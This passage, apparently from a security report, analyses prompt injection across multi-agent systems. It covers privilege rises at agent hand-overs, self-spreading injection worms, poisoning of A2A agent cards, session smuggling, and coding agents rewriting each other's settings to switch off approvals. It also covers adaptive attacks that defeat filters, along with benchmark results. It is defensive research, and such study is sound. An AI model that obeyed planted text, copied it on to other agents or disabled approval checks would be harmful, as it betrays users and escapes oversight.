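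| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 | About 82% |

Claude 4 Opus ran two of the six versions when they came from the user and five when they came from another agent. A version of DeepSeek-R1 ran all six from the user but only four from another agent, and a general trust in other agents doesn't explain that drop.

The request also changed with the sender. The user and document versions surrounded the command with text urging the model to run it, and some models recognised this as malicious. The second agent received only the bare command, and its system message assigned it the role of carrying out operations when other agents called on it. The comparison lacks a condition in which the user sends the same bare command to an agent with the same system message.

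A smaller test suggests that the surrounding text mattered. Three of the models got a tool that could only check whether a network address responds, and the attacker added a harmful command to the address. All three passed the addition to the tool when it came from a user or a document. When it came from another agent, they extracted the address and dropped the rest. If trust in other agents were the main cause, the attack should have worked at least as well by that route. (It did work on all three again when the tool had an option for running other commands.)

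All the models in both studies are more than a year old, and those that Triedman and colleagues used date from 2024, so the success rates reported in both are a poor guide to current agents. Hand-overs still helped the attacker in the study by He and colleagues, which used much newer models. This is better evidence that the problem has lasted, though its cause remains uncertain.

### Carrying the origin label through every hand-over

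If the harness causes the problem by assigning a higher level, it could instead save each text's origin level and never present the text above it. For a text $t$ with several sources, the safest rule is to use the lowest of their levels:

$$\ell(t) = \min_{s \in \mathrm{sources}(t)} P(s)$$

As with the permissions in a chain of narrowing tokens, the level could then fall at each hand-over but not rise.

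Applying this rule strictly would stop most of the help desk's delegation. Anything the triage agent writes after reading a ticket may depend on the ticket, so the harness would have to label it as tool-level text. The bakery owner's change of address would reach the records agent as a tool result, with no request in a user message. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a tool result has no authority by default, so the records agent would have no reason to make the change.

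A more precise label would require knowing which parts of the context led the model to write each sentence, and Siu and colleagues concede that nobody can yet work this out reliably. A task that the triage agent took entirely from the clerk's words would therefore get the same low label as one it copied from a hostile ticket.

In a more practical design, the harness would copy the clerk's standing task into the user message and put the triage agent's request in a tool result, along with the ticket and the account number from sign-in. The records agent could then change the bakery's address, because the clerk wants tickets resolved and the bakery asked for the change. It could also detect that the request to delete the florist's account came from somebody else's account. This design restores the label and some of the missing context, so it might help whether the results from He and colleagues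 are explained by the missing label or the missing context.

But it gives the subagent more to read, which removes part of the reason for using one, and it puts the attacker's original text into a second context. The clerk's standing task is also so broad that a model could interpret almost any ticket as part of it.

For routine work, the company can write the user message in advance and leave blanks for details such as the new address. The ticket then supplies the details but can't change the instruction around them. This resembles a parameterised query, except that a model may still misread the contents of a blank as an instruction. The approach also doesn't suit the operations agent, because the company can't write instructions for every server repair in advance.

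Text from other agents could also have its own level. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* already ranks conversation history between the user and tool levels, and delegated tasks could have a similar rank. But a ticket passed on in a delegated task would still rank higher than it did originally, and models would need training to treat the new level correctly.

Text can also lose authority, as stored goals in Qwen Code show. The harness only reminds the agent that a goal exists, and the agent fetches the text with a tool call, so the text arrives with the authority of a tool result. According to He and colleagues, only users can set these goals, so the design lowers the authority of text that the user wrote. A model that gave tool results no authority might stop pursuing the goal.

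A person can also legitimately raise a text's level. If the clerk reads a proposed weekly task and approves its exact wording, the harness can label it as the clerk's. This would work for schedules, stored goals and new subagents, because people create them only occasionally. It would be impractical for every hand-over between agents, because the clerk would end up doing much of the triage agent's job.

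Claude Code checks the hand-over between agents rather than labelling the text that passes between them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in auto mode. Before a subagent starts, a reviewing model compares its task with the user's own messages and can block the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the reviewing model examines everything the subagent did and adds a warning to the subagent's report if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a change that gives this protection to users on several plans who never chose it.

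Checking before the hand-over is sensible because the reviewer can still tell the agent's words from the user's. But the check depends on a model's judgement, and the results on Claude Code suggest it can miss an attack. Anthropic reports the reviewer's error rates for several kinds of action, but not for the hand-over checks.

The benefit of carrying labels is equally hard to estimate. Triedman and colleagues list tagging agents' messages as a possible defence but leave testing it to others, and He and colleagues measured only attacks. Even if labels worked perfectly, an attacker could still use ordinary injection, which achieved seven of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI without any rise in level.

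## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

When one agent passes planted text to another, the attack usually stops at the second agent. It keeps spreading if it also makes each agent pass it on. Suppose a hostile email makes a help desk's mail agent copy the email's hidden text into the messages it sends. A florist's mail agent reads one of these messages and starts doing the same, and so do the agents of the florist's suppliers.

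By this definition, the ServiceNow attack did not spread, because the second agent, brought in by the ticket, did not bring in any others. The unauthorised version of Cline did not spread either. It was published once and downloaded thousands of times, but the installed copies passed nothing on. An error can also travel through several agents without any attack, for example when the triage agent misreads a ticket and the other three act on its mistaken note. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, involved messages among agents but no outside attacker.

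### Three conditions and a growth model

An attack can spread through a group of agents if:

1. the agents read content that an outsider can write,
2. their output carries that content, and
3. other agents read the output.

The help desk's mail agent meets all three conditions if its customers also use agents to read email. The second condition doesn't always depend on the model, since many mail programs quote the original message under a reply. An operations agent that reported only to the on-call engineer would not meet the third condition, even if planted text had badly misled it.

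How far the attack gets depends on the average number of new cases that each affected agent causes:

$$R = k \times p$$

Here $k$ is the number of other agents that read its output, and $p$ is the probability that one of them becomes affected and passes the attack on. Starting from one affected agent, the expected number of new cases in round $n$ is $R^n$. With 20 contacts, a small difference in $p$ changes the outcome:

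| | $p$ = 3% | $p$ = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per affected agent | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected new cases in round 5 | 0.08 | 10 |
| Expected new cases in round 10 | 0.006 | 110 |

If each compromised agent contacts 20 others and 3% of attempts succeed, the attack fades after an average of 2.5 cases, including the first. If 8% succeed, it grows. The threshold for 20 contacts is 5%, so a model that resists 97% of attempts could contain an attack that a model resisting 92% could not. But even at 3%, the attack grows once each agent has 34 contacts.

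The model assumes an endless supply of unaffected agents, although growth must slow once most contacts already carry the attack. It leaves out how long a round takes, whether anyone cleans up affected agents, and whether the text changes as agents copy it. It also gives only averages. Even at 8%, about a third of attacks that start with one agent would die out by chance, if each contact is independent.

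The average number of contacts can be misleading too. Suppose nine agents in ten have two contacts and the tenth has 182. The average is still 20, but with a 3% chance of infection per contact, an infected agent with two contacts causes 0.06 new cases on average, while one with 182 causes more than five. An attack could die out repeatedly among the agents with few contacts, then spread widely once it reaches a mail agent with many.

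### Morris II and Prompt Infection

The best-known early demonstration is Morris II, which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) describe in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. It is named after the 1988 internet worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. They wrote their own email assistants and tested them with Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. In one design, the assistant stored a hostile email and retrieved it later while drafting another message, so the text spread only when the user wrote to somebody. In the other, instructions embedded in an image made the assistant forward the image as soon as it arrived.

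A revised version of the study measured the first design with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers took 100 real emails from each of 20 Enron employees and added the hostile email to each mailbox. In about 20% of replies and expanded drafts, an assistant with 20 recalled emails in its context recalled the hostile one, copied its instructions exactly and added private information. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote a new email from a subject line alone.

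Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant with every fifth email. That rate is probably too high for a real office. Each test mailbox held only 100 emails, and in a mailbox of several thousand the hostile email would compete with far more messages. The hostile email in their test also began with a paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble the employees' other mail. When it began with a general greeting instead, the assistant retrieved it much less often. The worm also spreads only if the recipient uses a similar assistant and the sender doesn't notice a block of strange instructions and private details in the draft.

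The study calls the attack "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the term means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application still has to store the email, retrieve it and process it automatically.

In a simulated chain of employees, once the assistant had recalled the text, it copied the instructions and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails were in the context. The researchers also built a filter that detects output that repeats the input. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It will probably have more trouble when agents paraphrase the attack.

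*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) summarises a later version, which reports that each affected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. If only one recipient in ten used a vulnerable assistant, each affected assistant would compromise about two others, and the attack would still grow.

Morris II moved between different users' assistants. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied spread inside one application, where the first agent reads a document and passes its work down a line of others, such as a summariser and an editor. They tested agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user instructions, and hid attack text in synthetic emails, PDFs and retrieved web pages. They compared two kinds of attack text, one that told each agent to copy it and one that only tried to pass an order to the next agent.

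When every agent could see the whole message history, making the planted text copy itself raised the success rate of scams, malware links and false content by about 14% for GPT-4o and roughly tripled it for GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, text that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often than with a shared history, because one agent failing to pass it on broke the chain. In data theft with more than three agents and a shared history, text that did not copy itself did slightly better, probably because the agents had less to do.

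In Lee and Tiwari's tests, self-copying attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. Among the attacks that failed, GPT-4o ignored 66% and GPT-3.5 ignored 9%. Lee and Tiwari infer that GPT-4o recognises such attacks better, but percentages of failed attacks don't show how often each model resisted overall.

They also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one affected agent, the attack reached everyone in a town of 10 in an average of 4.7 turns and everyone in a town of 50 in about 10.7. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number of affected agents can at most double each turn, so reaching ten agents takes at least four turns. The attack text must therefore have spread in most conversations. The researchers made this easier by letting the text override the agents' system instructions. Even so, the attack died out after three turns without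 a line that inflated its importance score in the agents' memories.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message. This label alone lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5%. It stopped every attack when they combined it with a symbol that marked agents' text, but they tested only handmade attacks and expect automatically generated ones to get through.

### Tests on real agent software

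Both studies from 2024 used models that are now obsolete and applications that the researchers had built themselves. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first published as *ClawWorm*) used an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on developers' machines. OpenClaw agents can talk to each other in shared chat channels.

In the attack, an affected agent persuades another to add the attacker's text to the instruction file it loads at startup. The text makes that agent carry out a harmful task at each restart and try the same attack on other agents in its channels. The researchers tried three routes: a link to a web page, a recommended skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and the full text in a chat message. An affected agent had up to three attempts at each target, of up to eight conversation turns each. A trial succeeded if the target saved the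 text, carried out the task after a restart and included the attack in a later reply.

| Model | Web page | Marketplace skill | Chat message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
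| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Repeated attempts made it more likely to succeed against every model, so testing each agent only once would underestimate the spread. None of the five models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and newer versions of some have come out since the tests.

The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for chat messages. Passing on a link or the name of a skill doesn't change what the next agent will find there, but an agent passing on the full text has to write it out again. The wording became vaguer with each copy, until an order from a coordinator had turned into a suggestion from a peer. But taking down a single web page or skill would stop new infections through it.

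Zhang and colleagues calculate $R$ by multiplying the number of contacts per agent, five, by each model's success rate, which gives 4.2 for Minimax and 2.0 for Kimi. Their success rate counts only trials in which the harmful task ran, but an agent can spread the attack without running the task. Kimi passed the attack text on in 55% of trials, which would make its $R$ about 2.75 on this testbed.

They then projected the spread among 40,000 agents. If operators cleaned 5% of affected agents in each round, about 95% or more would remain affected in the long run, whichever model they used. If operators cleaned half, between 37% and 58% would remain affected. At that cleaning rate and the average success rate, the attack died out when each agent had one contact but persisted when each had two.

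I would not read these projections as forecasts. They assume that every agent has the same number of contacts and becomes vulnerable again as soon as somebody cleans it, but an operator who removes hostile instructions would probably change a setting too. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where other messages compete for the model's attention and people may notice the requests.

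When the researchers blocked the shell commands that the harmful tasks needed, the tasks stopped, but the agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials. A company that monitored only for harmful commands would have missed the spread. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the spread entirely, because changes to the startup file never reached the real disk. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

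Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated a self-copying attack on a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. He hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot removes the formatting before it reads, so the model receives the text in full, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. When a user drafted a report from the document, Copilot halved the financial figures and copied the hidden text into the new file. That file could then affect the next report, even after somebody had deleted the original.

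Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft in March 2026. An update in April blocked his original wording, but a reworded version worked. Microsoft switched Copilot to GPT-5.5 on 14 July, and he had a working attack by the next day, using GPT-5.6. He published after 144 days with no fix in place (Joos, 2026, *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*). This is strong evidence that the attack could spread through a widely used product with a recent model, but weaker evidence about how fast it would spread, since the text moves only when a person uses an affected file as a source and shares the result.

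On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had found prompt injections that copy themselves in simulated agent environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the injected text into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tool calls. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) reports that code comments also carried the injections. OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such text.

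### No confirmed case outside a test

As of early October 2026, no self-spreading prompt injection had been publicly confirmed outside a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says Morris II shows that such an attack is feasible, but not that one has been observed on public email systems. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, an August 2026 post, the security commentator Miessler also treats the first large outbreak as still to come. He thinks attackers may be waiting until more people have connected agents to their email, which would raise $k$ in the growth model.

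The lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. Small outbreaks that died out after two or three agents could easily go unnoticed, because each step would look like an ordinary email or document.

Some reports of an "AI worm" describe a different kind of attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) presents malware that uses a language model to find and exploit flaws in other machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines over seven days in a closed network of 33, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). The machines it attacks don't need to run an agent, so protecting agents from planted text would not stop it.

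### Agents from different organisations

When companies connect their agents to each other's, the agents have more contacts, and an attack can spread from one company to another. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets an agent find agents elsewhere and give them tasks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its abilities and skills, its network address and how a caller must authenticate.

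The agent's operator writes the card, so a claim in it that the agent checks payments doesn't show that the agent does this well or honestly. The card can also carry an attack. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a hostile operator who puts instructions in the card, which the calling agent's model reads while deciding where to send a task. Tool descriptions from an outside MCP server carry the same risk.

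If the bookkeeping company's records agent connects to a payment company's agent, authentication can prove that the other side controls the payment company's credentials, but not that the agent will behave well or that its operator wrote the text it sends. A legitimate payment agent that had picked up a self-spreading instruction from an email would still authenticate correctly.

A2A sessions can last for many exchanges, and the agents remember what came before, so a rogue remote agent has repeated chances to slip extra instructions in among normal requests and answers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this attack in October 2025 as "agent session smuggling".

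Suppose the records agent asks whether the bakery's last payment has arrived. A rogue payment agent could first answer correctly, then ask for the invoice number, then for the billing address to "match" the payment, and eventually for details of other customers. Each request looks like a small step from the previous one. Unlike a hostile document, which gets one fixed attempt, a rogue agent can change its approach when the other agent hesitates. This fits the AgentWorm results, in which repeated attempts raised the success rate for every model.

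Unit 42 stresses that it found no flaw in A2A itself. The attack relies on one agent's trust in another, so it could work over any protocol that retains earlier exchanges. It spreads only if the misled agent then does the same to other agents it communicates with.

### Agents that share a machine

Developers often run several coding agents on one computer, and each agent keeps its settings in files. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could get GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings and switch off the approvals meant to restrain it. Well-designed agents have since blocked changes to their own settings, but when different agents run in one place, one could still edit another's settings (Willison, 2025).

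In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Rehberger describes how one compromised agent can rewrite a second agent's configuration to give it more abilities. The second agent can then do the same for the first. This can work because each agent protects its own files but may treat another agent's settings as ordinary files. Both usually run under the developer's account, so the operating system permits the edits.

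Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested the technique independently and found that it still worked as agents got better at protecting themselves. This is unsurprising, since better protection of one agent's files doesn't protect another agent's.

On a single computer, the attack soon runs out of agents to affect, so the main danger there is the extra power it gives the attacker. It can spread further if the altered file is in a shared project folder, because colleagues' agents may load it too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks that made three hops between different agent frameworks through files that agents load automatically, without needing a separate version for each framework.

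## How often models and filters stop planted text

Whether an attack works or spreads depends on how often an agent acts on planted text. Developers try to lower that rate by training the model to resist such text, marking untrusted text, or adding a separate filter. Each defence can fail by missing planted text or by rejecting something the company needed.

### What each defence learns

A model learns the instruction hierarchy from examples, so it tends to resist planted instructions best in situations that resemble those examples. It may obey instructions in a stranger's ticket if it has had too little of this training, but too much may lead it to ignore a project's README file or refuse the bakery owner's change of address because her request came in a tool result.

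OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that improved through self-play, or competition between models. OpenAI now also trains its other models against these attacks, while trying to keep them willing to do legitimate work.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching change the input without changing the model. Spotlighting adds special markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both add little overhead and block nothing outright, but their effectiveness depends on how well the model already follows such cues.

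A classifier is a second, usually smaller model that scores a text as safe or hostile. It learns from harmless prompts and known attacks. The company chooses the score at which it blocks a text, and a stricter setting catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

Because hostile text is rare, most of a filter's warnings can be false. Suppose the help desk gets 10,000 tickets a month, ten of them hostile, and its filter catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter flags nine hostile tickets and about 100 harmless ones, so about 92% of its warnings are false. Google had the same problem when it searched the web for planted instructions, because most of the first matches came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

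Whether a classifier catches an attack also depends on what the attack looks like. In LogJack, log formatting hid planted commands from commercial filters. Shah tested an open-source classifier from Protect AI as well, and it flagged one of the 32 attack records and one harmless record.

A model may also recognise an attack and still do something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected an injection in 115 of Shah's 160 trials with the active prompt and issued a dangerous command in 31. Shah concludes that detection and resistance are distinct abilities, but these totals can't prove it because they add up to less than 160, so every dangerous command could have come in a trial where the model detected no injection. The Gemini run described earlier is better evidence, because the model removed the suspicious part of a planted command and ran the rest.

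### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the twelve defences that Narisetty and colleagues cited as a warning. Developers had mostly tested these defences on fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence, using a loop that proposes texts, scores them, keeps the best and tries again. Some loops used reinforcement learning, and others used a language model to rewrite promising texts. The researchers also held an attack competition with more than 500 people.

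Ten of the defences target prompt injection. The table shows the results for nine of them:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% each |
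| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

On AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, success against the two marking methods had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls, the tool results probably contain an instruction. An attacker who knew this could write text that took effect only in the first run. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign of an attack. Nasr and colleagues got past it every time with text that subtly redefined the task.

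Many of the texts that the classifiers missed looked like ordinary business notes and presented the harmful step as company policy. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag many real notes about policy.

Unlike a stranger using the help desk's web form, these attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search for ways past the classifiers used each classifier's score as feedback. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether an attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They also warn against comparing the rates between defences, since the tests differed.

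Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. This holds for a determined attacker who can keep trying, but it is too strong for a company that mostly receives attacks copied from the internet. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Nasr and colleagues' results are also weaker evidence about OpenAI's newer training. They explain that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that searched for new attacks as it went gave meaningful protection. StruQ and MetaSecAlign failed in the same way as the fixed-set training, but OpenAI's training against GPT-Red is closer to the kind that searches for new attacks.

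### What the 2026 tests measured

AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks, was the usual public test for some time. According to VentureBeat, Meta's PromptGuard classifier and a second model that audits the agent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Adaptive attacks get past some classifiers, including PromptGuard on its own, more than 90% of the time. Developers have since retired several older tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

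Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports tests of the model in three settings. The results below are for models that reason before acting. A scenario counts as breached if any attempt at it succeeded.

| Setting and model | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Scenarios breached, off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios breached, on |
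|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Desktop, Opus 5 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Desktop, Mythos 5 | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser, Mythos 5 | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

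Both the settings and the attackers differed. In the coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models. In the desktop tests, it tuned its attacks to the test cases themselves. The browser attacks came from professional testers, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model would always see the planted text. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 failed about 66 times as often in the browser as in coding, so a single failure rate can't describe how well a model resists planted text.

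In the coding and desktop tests, the safeguards were classifiers that inspect tool results. The browser tests used auto mode, which adds a classifier for risky tool calls. Anthropic says these two layers fail independently because one checks what comes in and the other what goes out. That isn't guaranteed, since planted text that resembles a normal business request could look harmless to the first classifier, and the resulting action could look harmless to the second. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still good evidence that auto mode helps. By the formula used for LogJack, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.8% of similar scenarios.

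A model that resists every attack in one test may not resist a new attacker. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding test in February. In the July test, a later model, Opus 4.8, failed in 7.03% of attempts with reasoning and 17.44% without. The attacks had probably improved between the two tests.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. He arranged a website so that the model's own reasonable steps ended up running his code, without the site ever telling the model to do anything harmful. A defence that looks for hostile instructions has little to find in such an attack,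 as with false evidence.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's own attacker, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks from the GPT-Red approach, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. Astra's score of 99.99% for direct conflicts between instructions covers users who try to override the rules, not instructions that a stranger plants in a ticket.

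Independent competitions test models against attackers with different habits. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%), including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had to make the agent act harmfully and hide this from the user, which is harder than causing harm alone. The Decoder covered a larger competition in 2025, with 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes.

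The per-attempt success rate in a competition depends partly on how participants work. Someone who sends 50 rough drafts before finding a text that works has a success rate of about 2%, but has still broken the model.

Anthropic also tested models on 1,130 attacks from the 2026 competition's organisers, all of which had worked well across several models. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it switched off its own extra safeguards, while the other companies' safeguards may have been on. The attacks were ready-made, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

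Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also supplies testing tools to AI companies. The choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal.

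Even the best scores don't rule out other attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on models from every major provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security vendor, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

### What happens when attackers try again

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

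$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.026%. This is one reason Anthropic still called a 1% attack success rate in its browser extension a "meaningful risk".

Real attempts are often not independent. The table compares the formula with measured results, including one reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

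| Test, safeguards off where known | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, competition attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, competition attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The formula predicts too many breaches because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In Opus 5's desktop test, for example, the attacker succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so the success rate in that one was about 7.5%. At that rate, 20 attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success.

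This happens because each further increase in $p$ adds less to the chance of at least one success. If half of all targets have a $p$ of 2% and the other half can't be breached, the average is still 1%, but 200 attempts against a randomly chosen target succeed only about 49% of the time. A company needs to know whether its own setup is one of the easy targets, which it can't learn from an average over someone else's scenarios.

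Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so a success rate measured on first attempts underestimates the chance of success on later ones.

If 200 agents running the same model read the same planted text on a web page, it may fail on nearly all of them or work on nearly all of them. The expected number of compromised agents is the same as if the attempts were independent, but a bad outcome compromises far more of them.

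Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. The point about detection is reasonable for email, where a clerk may notice the tenth strange message. It is less reassuring for a server log, because a public website gets failed requests all day and a stranger can add a few hundred more without looking unusual.

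### Why one study found 85% and another found nothing

Tenet claimed that attacks on coding agents through false Sentry error reports succeeded 85% of the time. A study by He and colleagues tried ordinary planted text on two of the same products, Claude Code and Codex, and achieved none of its 13 objectives, with up to ten attempts at each. If each attempt had an 85% chance of success, ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 170 million, so the two studies must have measured different things.

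| | Tenet | He and colleagues, ordinary planted text |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Fix the unresolved errors | Set up and start an application |
| How the text appears | As the error service's own advice | As text in the project folder |
| What the agent can see | A command that downloads a program | The harmful code itself |
| What counts as success | Apparently, running the command | One of 13 specific harmful outcomes |
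| Models | Not clear from the press coverage | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |

The most important difference is probably whether the agent could see the harm. The agent in Tenet's attack could not see what the downloaded program would do, while He and colleagues left their harmful code in plain text. They succeeded with hidden code in installed subagents, which supports this explanation but does not prove it, because that text also had a higher instruction level.

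Whether an agent follows a planted command also depends on the user's request. An agent asked to fix errors is already likely to run commands, so the planted one looks like part of the job. Opening remote access to the machine fits less well with a request to start an application. Narisetty and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the differences they found between tasks on AgentDojo.

Model versions or the way Tenet counted attempts could explain some of the gap. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same agents Tenet's error reports twice, once with the downloaded program's code visible and once without. Until someone runs it, a company whose agents read error reports should give more weight to Tenet's result, despite its weak documentation, because the task is closer to its own.

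### Planted text on the public web

All these rates come from tests in which someone was trying to break an agent. Google's April 2026 study instead looked for injections that people had published on the web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for common injection phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each match and whether it looked out of place. People reviewed the results.

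Much of the planted text they found was mild. Some sites had joke instructions for AI assistants to change their tone, and others had instructions to add useful context to summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them, in at least one case with text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finished loading.

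A few pages tried to steal data, and several contained commands to delete a reader's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Most of these pages looked like individual experiments or pranks.

Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The figure also covers only three months and only attacks that use recognisable phrases. The search would probably have missed attacks written like business notes, as many were in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

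There is little evidence of criminal tools for planting instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and thinks they suggest "organized tooling". Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Shared templates show that people copy attack text, but they may not come from criminal tools. Ordinary businesses use the free tools that Microsoft traced for planting recommendations, and those also produce shared text.

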